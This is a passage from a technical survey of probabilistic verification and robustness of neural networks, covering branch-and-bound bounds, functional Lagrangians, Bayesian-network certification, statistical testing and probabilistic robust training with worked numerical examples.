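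Their main contribution is to train the model so that these bounds are small. For handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1, an ordinary autoencoder had a mean squared error of 0.0023 on unaltered images, but the certified limit on its error was 0.1426. After certified training, the error rose slightly to 0.0027 and the certified limit fell to 0.0089. The allowed failure probability was 5%, and the models had between 32 and 64 latent variables. Certified training took longer. On small colour photographs with changes of up to 8/255, it took 296 minutes instead of 45. The large gap between the ordinary model's error and its certified limit suggests that a certificate for a decoder trained without verification in mind may be sound but too loose to use.

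### Branch and bound for probabilities

None of the methods so far is complete, but branch and bound can be in principle. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) divide the space of random inputs into boxes and bound the network's output on each. Boxes where the rule provably holds raise the lower bound on the probability of obeying it, and boxes where it provably fails reduce the upper bound. The algorithm then splits the undecided boxes that hold the most probability.

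For the running example at x = 1, their method cuts the line of possible z at 0, then at 1, 2 and 4. All draws below 2 satisfy the rule and all draws above 4 break it. The piece from 2 to 4 is still undecided, so the failure probability lies between 0.00003 and 0.023. The next cut, at 3, falls on the boundary, and further cuts bring both bounds towards 0.00135. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds always converge in this way under mild conditions, mainly that the network's output has probability zero of landing exactly on the rule's boundary.

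The weakness is the number of boxes, since halving each of ten latent variables gives 1,024 boxes and halving each of 50 gives about 10¹⁵. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the state of individual ReLUs instead of cutting the input space. In each branch they bound the network by linear functions, then find the probability that a Gaussian vector satisfies a set of linear inequalities. They prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. In the experiments, however, they estimated these probabilities by sampling because exact calculation was too slow in high dimensions, so the results are statistical certificates, with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

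Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, return to cutting the input space but choose the cuts more carefully. They run the network on random samples to find roughly where outputs change from safe to unsafe, then fit a regression tree, a simple model that divides space into boxes, to that boundary. An ordinary verifier then checks each box. The final bounds do not depend on the samples' accuracy, because the samples only guide the cuts.

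| Work | Random inputs | Largest networks tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boetius and colleagues | 1 to 8 | one layer of 10,000 neurons; ten layers of 10 | solved 7 of 8 problems in their new benchmark within an hour |
| Wang and Tsiotras | 784 (digits) | ten layers of 1,024 neurons | decided 57% of problems within two minutes |
| Wang and Tsiotras | 3,072 (colour photographs) | ten layers of 1,024 neurons | decided 100% of problems within two minutes |
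| Li and colleagues | 5 (collision avoidance) | six layers of 50 neurons | gap between bounds of 0.015 to 0.076 |
| Li and colleagues | 9 (rocket landing) | five layers of 20 neurons | gap between bounds of 0.08 to 0.65 |

The networks of Wang and Tsiotras look far larger than the others, but their task was easier. They added a small amount of Gaussian noise to a correctly classified image and checked only whether the label stays the same with probability at least 0.95. When the noise is small, most ReLUs never switch, so few splits are needed. A decoder's latent variables have a standard deviation of 1 and account for all the variety in the model's outputs, so high success rates on noisy photographs do not imply similar rates for a decoder with as many latent variables. Convolutional networks were harder even with small noise. On colour photographs, the better of Wang and Tsiotras's two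 splitting strategies decided a third of the problems for the largest convolutional network, which had four hidden layers.

Neither way of splitting is best for every network. On Wang and Tsiotras's problems for collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, the tool of Boetius and colleagues decided 92%, while Wang and Tsiotras's own tool decided 48%. On the ten-layer network for digits, the tool of Boetius and colleagues decided 7%, while Wang and Tsiotras's decided 57%.

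The bounds that Li and colleagues report show how demanding a small ε is. They tested nine collision-avoidance networks with Gaussian inputs. A basic form of branch and bound failed to finish on any of them within two hours, while their method, run in parallel, took between 47 seconds and about six and a half minutes per network. But if the rule had to hold with probability at least 0.99, as in the 2018 experiment, their bounds would prove it for none of the nine. They would disprove it for three, whose upper bounds are below 0.99, and leave the other six undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still explode as inputs are added.

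All three tools assume one fixed distribution over all of the network's inputs. They can therefore check a sampling model at a single conditioning input x, with z as the random part, but can't directly check every x in a set. One possible extension is to count a box of draws as safe only if the rule holds there for all x, which would yield the stronger, simultaneous claim. Another is to also split the set of conditioning inputs and bound the failure probability separately on each piece. Bayesian networks are a further obstacle because they usually have far more weights than inputs. Boetius and colleagues exclude them for this reason, and say that restricting the problem to networks with fixed weights makes their method both complete and practical.

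## Limits on the output distribution, for a whole set of input distributions

A network that samples turns one input into a distribution of outputs. If the input is random too, as with a photograph that contains sensor noise, the network turns a distribution of inputs into a distribution of outputs. Berrada and colleagues write their specifications at this level. Let φ be the network, p an input distribution and φ(p) the resulting output distribution. A specification then reads

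ψ(φ(p)) ≤ 0 for every p in P.

P is a set of input distributions, and ψ is a functional, a rule that assigns one number to a whole distribution. For example, ψ could be the average output minus 1.3, or the probability of a wrong label minus ε.

Many earlier specifications are special cases of this one. A point distribution puts all its probability on a single input. If P contains the point distribution for every image close to a given one, and the network draws no random numbers, the specification is local robustness. With the same P, a network that samples, and "probability of failure minus ε" as ψ, it is the high-probability specification of the previous section. If P contains one distribution, such as a fixed image plus Gaussian noise, the specification limits how often random noise causes an error. The claim that a single draw of the network's random numbers is safe for all inputs at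 once does not fit directly, because it concerns many outputs that share a draw.

The new cases are sets that contain more than one input distribution but not every distribution, for example all noise distributions that average to zero and stay within ±0.04 per pixel. Without the zero-average restriction, P would contain every distribution on the allowed images. When ψ is an expectation, the worst of these distributions puts all its probability on the worst image, so the specification reduces to ordinary robustness. A set of distributions therefore gives a weaker requirement than ordinary robustness only if it excludes some of the point distributions, which put all their probability on one image.

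### Specifications on averages

A classifier trained on digits should not be confident when it is given a letter. Bayesian and dropout networks average their label probabilities over many draws. Suppose that on some unfamiliar image half the draws give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other half give "dog" 0.99. Every output is confident, but the average gives each label about 0.5, so the prediction people use is properly unsure. Berrada and colleagues require the expected softmax probability of every label to stay below a threshold. This network could meet that requirement, but it would fail a rule that limits the confidence of each output.

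The average over draws has to come after the softmax. Suppose label A's score is 20 higher than label B's in a quarter of the draws and 2 lower in the rest. The average difference is 3.5 in A's favour, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.97 for A. But averaging the probabilities gives A only 0.34, so the network predicts B.

Berrada and colleagues list two further specifications that they did not test. One requires the expected entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, not to fall when the variance of the input noise rises. The other limits the expected reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder for every image in a set. A limit on an average still allows rare large errors. If the expected error is at most τ, the error can reach 10τ in up to 10% of draws.

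### Multipliers that are functions

The 2018 method attached one multiplier to each equation between layers. Here the equations link distributions, so the probability of each possible value y of a layer's activations must equal the probability that the previous layer produces y. Each y therefore has its own constraint and its own multiplier. The multipliers for a layer form a function λ(y), and Berrada and colleagues call the result a functional Lagrangian.

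When ψ is an expectation, a short calculation gives the same bound. Take a network with two layers, let x₁ and x₂ be the values after each, and let c(x₂) be the score whose expectation we want to bound. For any functions λ₁ and λ₂,

E[c(x₂)] = E[λ₁(x₁)] + E[λ₂(x₂) − λ₁(x₁)] + E[c(x₂) − λ₂(x₂)],

because the added terms cancel. Now replace each part by the largest value it could take on its own. For the first part, this is the maximum over the input distributions in P. For the second, it is the maximum over single values of x₁, after averaging over the second layer's random weights. For the third, it is the maximum over single values of x₂. The sum of the three maxima can't be smaller than the true expectation, so the bound is sound for any choice of λ₁ and λ₂. A deeper network adds one more maximum per layer. The argument does assume that the random weights of different layers are independent.

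The bound is exact when λ₂ = c and λ₁(x₁) is the expected final score given x₁. The second and third parts are then zero everywhere, and the first is the quantity we wanted. But computing this λ₁ means solving the original problem for the rest of the network, which is NP-hard in general. For functionals that are not expectations, such as the variance of the output, the theorem's bound is still sound but is not guaranteed to be exact.

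In practice, Berrada and colleagues choose a simple family of functions and search it by gradient descent. They can solve the separate maximisations approximately during the search, but the final evaluation has to be exact or an upper bound.

### What simple multipliers give up

An example shows how much the bound depends on the family of input distributions. Suppose 100 pixels each carry independent noise with mean zero that stays within ±0.04, and let h be the sum of the noise, which lies between −4 and 4. We want to bound the probability that h ≥ 2. This probability is the expectation of the score c(h), which is 1 if h ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise. If we use only the range of h, the bound is 1.

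The best linear multiplier is λ(h) = (h + 4)/6. It is never below c(h) in the allowed range, and its expectation is 4/6, so the bound is 0.667. A linear multiplier uses only the mean of the noise, just as the straight line that gave the earlier bound of 0.684 used only the mean of X.

An exponential multiplier, λ(h) = exp(γ(h − 2)), is also never below c(h). Its expectation is a product of 100 factors, one per pixel, because the pixels are independent. Every distribution with mean zero and range ±0.04 satisfies

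E[exp(tω)] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) with σ = 0.04,

where ω is the noise at one pixel. With the best γ, which is 12.5, the bound on the probability is about 0.000004.

Berrada and colleagues use a multiplier of this kind, the sum of a linear and an exponential function, at the first layer and linear multipliers at later layers. They describe noise that satisfies the inequality as sub-Gaussian. However, the maximisation at the next layer no longer has a closed form, so they bound it by solving a convex problem, which can make the bound somewhat looser.

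When all the multipliers are linear, the closed-form maximisation for a layer with random weights uses only the average weights. The spread of the weights then affects the result only through the range assumed for each neuron, and the procedure is the same as for a deterministic network. For a network without randomness, linear multipliers reproduce a dual method from 2018, and quadratic multipliers reproduce a known relaxation that requires more computation.

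The final softmax needs separate treatment. To find the exact maximum, Berrada and colleagues check every combination of which labels' scores are at their lower limit, at their upper limit or in between. Ten labels give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, which a cluster can handle in milliseconds, but a hundred labels would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to check.

### What the 2021 experiments certified

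The networks in the experiments were not trained to be easy to verify. Detection of unfamiliar images is measured by the AUC, the probability that a random familiar image receives a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The certified AUC is calculated by assuming that each unfamiliar image receives the highest confidence the verifier cannot rule out. Classification is measured by the share of the first 500 test images on which the network provably keeps the correct label. The baseline propagates ranges through the layers. The last column gives the result under the strongest attack found, so the true value lies between the last two columns.

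| Task | Network | Allowed change per pixel | Baseline | Functional Lagrangian | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect CIFAR-100 images (trained on CIFAR-10) | VGG-64, dropout | up to 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |
| Detect EMNIST characters (trained on MNIST digits) | two layers of 128, random weights | up to 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Classify MNIST digits | one layer of 512, random weights | up to 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
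| Detect unfamiliar images under random noise | convolutional network, no randomness | within ±0.04, mean zero | 5.4% | 23.2% | not reported |

The rise from 0% to 29.5% is large, but a certified AUC of 29.5% doesn't prove that the detector is better than chance, because a detector that ignores the image and assigns random scores has an AUC of 50% whatever an attacker does. Of the detectors tested, only the small network in the second row had a certified AUC above 50%, and that fell to 36.1% when the allowed change grew to 0.05.

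The first row also involves little randomness. VGG-64 is an image network with about half a million parameters, but dropout, at a rate of 0.2, acts only on the 128 neurons before the final layer. The allowed change of 0.001 is as small as in the two-layer Bayesian tests described earlier. The experiment does show that the method runs on a network of this size, adding a median of about 49 seconds per image to the baseline's 372.

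The results are most convincing for the digit classifiers. For the network in the table, the gap between what Berrada and colleagues proved and what an attack achieved is only about eight percentage points. The gap was much wider for a network with two layers and 1,024 neurons, with 42.4% certified and 74.8% under attack, even though the allowed change was only 0.001. Each image took almost nine extra minutes on a GPU.

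In the last row, the network is deterministic and the input is random. Linear multipliers gave 5.6%, hardly more than the baseline, so almost all of the gain came from the exponential term. Berrada and colleagues require the noise to stay within ±0.04 and to satisfy the sub-Gaussian inequality with σ = 0.1. Any zero-mean noise in that range already satisfies the inequality with σ = 0.04, so the second condition excludes only noise with a nonzero mean. Using σ = 0.04 in the calculation would therefore have been valid and might have raised the certificate. In the example with 100 pixels, the bound is 0.135 with σ = 0.1 and 0.000004 with σ = 0.04.

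### Ranges, truncation and a method without it

The method needs a range for every neuron before it starts, and its results depend heavily on how tight these ranges are. Berrada and colleagues repeated the experiment on the digit classifier in the table with the simplest layer-by-layer ranges. The certified share fell from 74.6% to 57.0%, below the 60.2% that the baseline reached with tighter ranges and no functional multipliers.

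The need for finite ranges also rules out Gaussian weights, so Berrada and colleagues cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations from its mean. The classifier in the table has more than 400,000 weights, and the probability that a draw from the full Gaussian puts all of them within that range is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The certificate therefore formally covers almost none of the weight draws from the original model.

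The truncated network may still predict much as the original does, since cutting off a single weight at three standard deviations reduces its spread by only 1.3%. As in the 2018 bound, one could cover the full Gaussian by adding the probability of draws outside the box, because a label's probability never exceeds 1. With a cutoff at six standard deviations, this would add less than 0.001 for this network, but each weight's range would be twice as wide as with a cutoff at three, which would loosen the neurons' ranges.

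*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) avoids truncation. It works backwards from the last layer, using the same recursion that defines the best multipliers in the functional Lagrangian, to express the expected final output as a function of each layer's values. These functions can't be computed exactly, so the method encloses each one between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. For fixed values at one layer, Gaussian weights make each neuron's input at the next layer Gaussian, and the mean of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian has a simple formula. The method therefore averages over the weights instead of assuming the worst combination, and it bounds the contribution of the tails separately.

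Both methods were tested on a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons, fitted to a noisy sine wave. On a small interval of inputs, the functional Lagrangian bounded the average output between −7.07 and 9.31 with truncation at three standard deviations, and between −1.68 and 0.59 with truncation at one. The bounds from BNN-DP were tighter than both. On a digit classifier with one layer of 512 neurons, Adams and colleagues used BNN-DP to certify changes of up to 0.0131 per pixel on average, compared with 0.0070 for the functional Lagrangian with truncation at five standard deviations.

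Adams and colleagues object that truncation at three standard deviations covers only 0.1% of the weight distribution even for a network with two layers of 48 neurons. That is correct, but truncation at five standard deviations covers more than 99% for the same network. The older method did better on only one group of networks. On a convolutional network for pictures of clothing, it certified changes of up to 0.00112, while BNN-DP certified 0.00065. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking share of the weight distribution that the older method covers. However, a network of this design has at most about 100,000 Gaussian weights, and a cut-off at five standard deviations keeps roughly 94% of their distribution, so truncation may not explain much of the gap. BNN-DP was far faster on the convolutional networks for clothing, averaging 3.7 seconds compared with 545.5 for the older method.

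BNN-DP takes a set of inputs and bounds the average prediction for each one. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* gives sound bounds for the same property, which it calls "decision robustness". Neither addresses sets of input distributions, the other half of the 2021 formulation.

### Choosing the set of distributions

Berrada and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the uncertainty can make a system look more reliable than it is. In the example with 100 pixels, suppose the noise moves all pixels together, by +0.02 two-thirds of the time and by −0.04 otherwise. Each pixel still has mean zero and stays within ±0.04, but the sum is now 2 with probability 0.667. The bound of 0.000004 is too small by a factor of more than 100,000, while the bound from the linear multiplier, which did not assume independence, is exact. The certified AUC of 23.2% also assumes independent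 pixels, so it does not cover a change in lighting or a deliberate attack.

Later work considers other sets of input distributions. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) allows every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance γ of data about real people. In its simplest form, this distance is the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A person's violation is the largest difference between the network's output for that person and its output for someone similar, such as someone who differs only in race or gender. The specification limits the average violation under every allowed distribution.

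Wicker and colleagues use distributions because a guarantee for every conceivable input must also hold for absurd ones, such as a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. Earlier methods that sought this stricter guarantee had handled only networks with a few dozen hidden neurons, while theirs certified networks about a hundred times larger. The drawback is that average unfairness can stay low even when the network treats a few people very unfairly.

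Their calculation also starts from a narrower problem than the one they define. They shift each observed person as a whole, keep the average shift within γ, and look for the largest average violation. But a distribution within distance γ can also split one person's weight between two places. Suppose the data contains one person, γ is 0.5, and the violation is 1 for anyone at distance 1 or more from that person and 0 for anyone closer. Shifting the whole person by 0.5 causes no violation, while moving half the weight by 1 gives an average violation of 0.5. A bound that covers only whole-person shifts therefore doesn't establish the specification as defined.

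Other researchers bound the output distribution itself instead of a single quantity computed from it. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) gives guaranteed limits on the probability that an output stays below any given value, and these limits converge to the true probabilities. The method takes one fixed input distribution on a bounded box, and extending it to larger networks remains future work. Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025) handle sets of distributions in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*. They study systems that evolve in steps with fresh noise at each step, allow both the starting distribution and the noise distribution to vary within a Wasserstein distance, and compute sets guaranteed to contain every distribution that can result.

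*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) addresses unknown dependence between inputs. For each input, the user supplies upper and lower limits on the probability of staying below each value. The user also supplies upper and lower limits on the copula, the function that describes how the inputs depend on one another. The method propagates both sets of limits through the network and returns bounds on the probability that the output is safe. These bounds hold for every input distribution consistent with the limits. In the example, a user who knew nothing about how the pixels vary together could leave the dependence open instead of assuming independence. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of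 neurons per layer.

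## Probability over the inputs as well

When the set of input distributions contains only one distribution, the specification limits the overall failure rate but guarantees nothing about any single input. If the model also samples, the probability is taken over both the inputs and the model's random draws. In the running example f(x, z) = x + 0.1z, about one draw in 740 fails at the hardest input, x = 1. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, only about one draw in 26,000 fails, because most values of x are far from the limit.

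Researchers have developed such specifications mainly for image classifiers that draw no random numbers. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, consider a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. They doubt that anyone could train such a network to be perfectly robust, or prove it robust if someone did. The manufacturer can't judge from a single counterexample whether the car is safe enough to sell, since the network might fail on half of all slightly altered images or on one in a billion. Webb and colleagues therefore measure the share of inputs on which the network breaks the rule.

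### Worst cases for security, failure rates for reliability

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of a classifier f at an input x as

PR(x, γ) = P(f(x′) = f(x)),

where x′ is a random perturbation of x at a distance of at most γ. The distribution of x′ is part of the definition, so someone has to choose it. Suppose it is uniform over the allowed region, and the network changes its label on a fraction 0.0001 of that region. Worst-case robustness fails, while probabilistic robustness is 0.9999.

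This definition compares the network's outputs with its own label for x, so a network that makes the same mistake every time scores 1. Studies of training usually require the correct label instead.

Zhao argues that worst-case tests suit security, where an attacker needs only one input that works, and that failure rates suit reliability and safety. Safety engineers already state their requirements as rates. For a system that runs continuously, such as flight control software, they limit the number of failures per unit of time. For one that acts on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, they limit the probability that it fails when needed. The risk only has to stay below an accepted threshold, which need not be zero.

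A figure like 0.9999 still has to be converted into such a rate. If a camera takes 30 frames per second and the noise in each is independent, a failure share of 0.0001 means one mislabelled frame about every five and a half minutes. The danger depends on the rest of the car, such as whether it brakes in response to a single frame. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of whole systems, and that the perturbation distribution has to match the conditions in which the system operates. Several studies have tried to derive claims about a system from robustness figures, but Zhao regards doing so rigorously as an open problem.

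Averaging probabilistic robustness over many images gives one number for the whole network, but that number can be high even when robustness is very poor on a few images.

### Proofs, certificates and estimates

Because the claim no longer covers every input, anyone who can run the model can test the claim by sampling. Proofs are also possible. The branch-and-bound tools described earlier compute sound bounds on this probability for small networks, and *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does so for larger ones with little extra computation by reusing the output of a worst-case verifier.

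Such a verifier encloses the margin, which is the predicted label's score minus a rival's, between linear functions of the pixels. Let the lower one have coefficients a and the value μ at the original image, and let each pixel move by at most r. A worst-case proof assumes that every pixel moves in the harmful direction, which lowers the function by r times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Independent random noise almost never does that. If the noise at each pixel is also symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

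P(margin ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2r²‖a‖²)),

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. For 784 pixels with coefficients of 1 and r = 0.1, the worst-case proof needs μ to be above 78.4. The bound on the failure probability falls below 0.0001 once μ passes about 12.

The measured gains were much smaller than this example suggests, because the linear function gets looser as r grows. On a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, the certified change per pixel rose from 0.027 in the worst case to 0.049 with probability 99.99%. On a seven-layer network for colour photographs, it rose only from 0.00189 to 0.00209. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised it only to 0.00210, so almost all of the remaining slack came from the linear bounds rather than the choice of probability.

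Weng and colleagues also treat Gaussian noise, but their result is approximate because the linear bounds hold only inside the box. As a rule of thumb, they allow a standard deviation of up to a third of the box's half-width. At that limit, a single pixel stays inside 99.7% of the time, but with independent noise, all 784 pixels of a digit stay inside only 12% of the time. Adding the probability of leaving the box, as Dvijotham and colleagues do for latent variables, would make the bound sound, but the bound would be useless at this limit unless the noise were smaller.

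*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) relies on sampling alone. Its tool, PROVERO, tests whether the share of bad inputs is at most a threshold θ. It returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the share is at most θ, and "no" with at least that probability if the share is above θ + η. This statistical certificate requires independent samples but no knowledge of the network's internals, so the method also works for networks that draw random numbers.

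The number of runs needed depends on how the tester uses the samples. If the tester fixes the number of samples in advance, a test with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 requires more than 55 million runs, or over 1,000 GPU hours for a large image network. PROVERO instead performs a series of tests that need fewer samples and stops when one is conclusive, which usually happens early if the true share is far from the threshold. If about 46,000 perturbed images produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 99% confidence that the true share is at most 0.0001.

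Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are much rarer than that. Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbed images and score each by how close the network comes to changing its label.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest scores, and note the lowest score among them as the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
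4. Repeat until the level reaches the point where the label changes, and multiply the shares.

If 0.0001 of the region is bad, this takes four rounds, since 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. A fraction of 10⁻¹² takes twelve rounds, while plain sampling would need about a trillion runs to produce one failure on average.

Exact verifiers had found that 172 of 500 properties could fail for a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and none for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest failures even with ten billion samples. Splitting also ran on an image network with about two million parameters, where each estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

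A counterexample proves that failure is possible, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. The procedure stops and returns zero when its estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and its random steps may never reach a small, isolated region of bad inputs. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that if an adversary picks the inputs, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than the share of inputs that are counterexamples.

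| Method | Main requirement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weng and colleagues, bounded noise | independent, symmetric noise; access to the weights | sound bound |
| Weng and colleagues, Gaussian noise | known covariance; access to the weights | approximation |
| Baluta and colleagues | independent samples | statistical certificate |
| Webb and colleagues | a score for how close each input is to failure | estimate, or proof that failure is possible |

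Zhao's survey lists 15 studies of how to measure such probabilities, and all but two concern classification or regression. One exception covers text-to-image models, which are closer to the models in the earlier sections. It randomly changes characters in the prompt and compares the set of images generated from the original prompt with the set generated from the altered one. Comparing sets is necessary because the model's output varies even when the prompt stays the same.

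### Measures between the average and the worst case

Engineers face the same choice between a share of cases and the worst case when they train a network. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Training on noisy images minimises the average loss over random perturbations, whereas adversarial training minimises the largest loss that an attack can find. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes minimising a quantile of the loss instead, which for a tolerance ρ is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of perturbations.

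Suppose the loss at some image is 0.1 for 99% of perturbations, 2 for another 0.99%, and 10 for the last 0.01%. The average is 0.12 and the maximum is 10. With ρ = 0.01, the quantile is 0.1, and it would stay there however large the worst 1% of losses were. Conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, which here is 2.08. It is never below the quantile, so reducing it also limits the quantile, and more perturbations contribute to its gradient than to the quantile's.

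Earlier methods compromised between the average and the maximum by using a norm with an adjustable exponent or a smoothed maximum. Robey and colleagues object that both are hard to optimise and that their parameters have no clear meaning, whereas setting ρ = 0.01 requires robustness to 99% of perturbations. They also prove that, in the high-dimensional settings they analyse, a classifier can meet the probabilistic requirement without losing accuracy on unaltered data, but must lose some to meet the worst-case requirement. In their 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, their method beat every alternative by six percentage points when they required robustness to 99% of perturbations.

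### Does probabilistic robustness need its own training?

Later results cast doubt on that advantage. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. They concluded that adversarial training generally gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it, so people who train for the worst case don't have to train for probabilistic robustness separately. Training for probabilistic robustness does not, in turn, provide worst-case robustness. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods designed specifically for probabilistic robustness.

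The table gives their results for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. PGD is the standard form of adversarial training, which finds each bad perturbation by repeated gradient steps. KL-PGD is a variant that uses a different loss to find the perturbation. AT-PR follows Zhao's proposal to train on the centre of the widest region of errors instead of the point with the highest loss. An image counts as robust if the network labels it correctly and keeps that label for at least 99% of uniform perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel. The last column is the product of the first and third columns of figures.

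| Training | Correct, unaltered | Correct under a strong attack | Robust, among correctly labelled images | Robust, among all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% |

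The comparison between training methods depends on which images are counted. PRBench's figures leave out images that the network mislabels before any perturbation, which favours methods that give up accuracy. When all test images are counted, training on uniform noise gives the largest robust share, seven points ahead of PGD, and even ordinary training is ahead of PGD. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider it a possible inconsistency that the code of Robey and colleagues includes the mislabelled images, since a network that stays wrong is not usefully robust. But the definition of Robey and colleagues requires the correct label, so such an image counts as a failure. Counting all the images is more relevant for someone who wants to know how often a deployed classifier will be right.

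The evidence for adversarial training is stronger when the noise is larger. With perturbations of up to 0.12 per pixel, the average probability of a correct label over all test images is 79.5% for PGD and 66.4% for training on uniform noise, again after multiplying by accuracy. Training on Gaussian noise, however, reaches 79.6% on the same test. When the test noise is Gaussian too, it reaches only 65.8%, compared with 76.7% for PGD. A pass through the data takes 3 seconds with noise training, 30 with PGD and 160 with AT-PR. The robustness from noise training also carries over better from training images to new ones, but it offers no protection against a deliberate attack.

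*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) again targets the probability directly. Its method generates adversarial examples by random steps that favour a high loss and closeness to the original image. It then gives less weight to the examples with the highest loss, so that training does not concentrate on rare extremes. Networks trained this way had higher probabilistic robustness than those trained with PGD, AT-PR and several other forms of adversarial training in all 16 comparisons, which covered two datasets, two network designs and four noise levels.

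The margins over the best rival were mostly small, ranging from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points at the highest noise level. The margins over PGD alone were larger. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 labels, the larger network scored 67.1% with the new method and 59.0% with PGD. But worst-case robustness was lower than after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 kept the correct label under attack for 32.5% of images, compared with 45.8%. The comparison included neither noise training nor conditional value-at-risk, so it doesn't show whether the new method beats the simplest one.

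That omission matters because the theory behind the method leads back to noise training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that they write in terms of entropy and the divergence between two distributions. Most of those terms cancel, which leaves

share of failures ≤ average loss under noise / smallest loss of any misclassified input.

The bound holds because each failure contributes at least the smallest possible failure loss to the average. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that minimum is at least 0.693, since a misclassified input gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. The bound's numerator is the average loss under random noise, which noise training aims to lower. The convergence theorem shows that, with enough samples per image, the weighted gradient also approaches the gradient of that average.

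The method used in the experiments differs from the theory. It uses one perturbation per image and a much gentler weighting, exp(−β × loss), with 0.001 as an example value for β. At that value, examples with losses of 0 and 10 have weights within 1% of each other, so the procedure is close to ordinary adversarial training on randomly generated attacks. This makes it hard to explain why removing the weights lowered robustness from 67.1% to 64.0% for the larger network on CIFAR-100. At the highest noise level, adding the weights to PGD produced a gain of 3.2 points for that network and a drop of 1.1 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

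### When nobody knows the perturbation distribution

All these figures depend on an assumed distribution of perturbations, usually uniform or Gaussian. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that people who assess a real system rarely know the true distribution. They propose reporting the lowest probabilistic robustness across a set of plausible distributions. This value can't be below worst-case robustness, which is 1 if no perturbation changes the label and 0 otherwise.

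This approach requires choosing a set of distributions instead of a single distribution. In the region where a fraction 0.0001 is bad, suppose the set contains every distribution whose density is at most ten times the uniform density. The worst of these puts probability 0.001 on the bad part, so the conservative value is 0.999. If the limit is 10,000 times the uniform density, a distribution can lie entirely on the bad part, and the value is 0. Wang and colleagues prove that with an unrestricted set the measure equals worst-case robustness, as it does in the framework of Berrada and colleagues.

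Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution by training a small network to produce a mixture of Gaussians that makes the classifier fail as often as possible. They then estimate the failure rate on test images by sampling. Their results show that tests with uniform or Gaussian noise can greatly understate how often random perturbations cause errors. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, the classifier kept the correct label under 97.2% of uniform perturbations and 95.3% of Gaussian ones, but only 76.3% of those from the learned distribution. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, it did so under 95.2% of uniform perturbations and 53.2% of learned ones. Accuracy under the strongest attack was 0% on both datasets.

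However, the estimate can be higher than the true minimum because the search can miss the worst distribution, as happened in the ablation. When the mixture could depend only on the image's label, the search found a distribution under which ResNet-18 kept the correct label 64.9% of the time. When the mixture could depend on both the label and the image, the search found 76.3%, even though the extra freedom cannot raise the true minimum. Wang and colleagues use this less restricted version for their main results, so the value they report for this network is at least 11 points too high. A sound lower limit would need a verifier that covers the whole set of distributions, such as the functional Lagrangian.

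## The case for keeping the worst case

All the probabilistic specifications described so far permit some failures. Defenders of worst-case guarantees object that these failures may happen far more often than one would expect from ε, because attackers look for them, users can retry, and popular models handle enormous numbers of requests.

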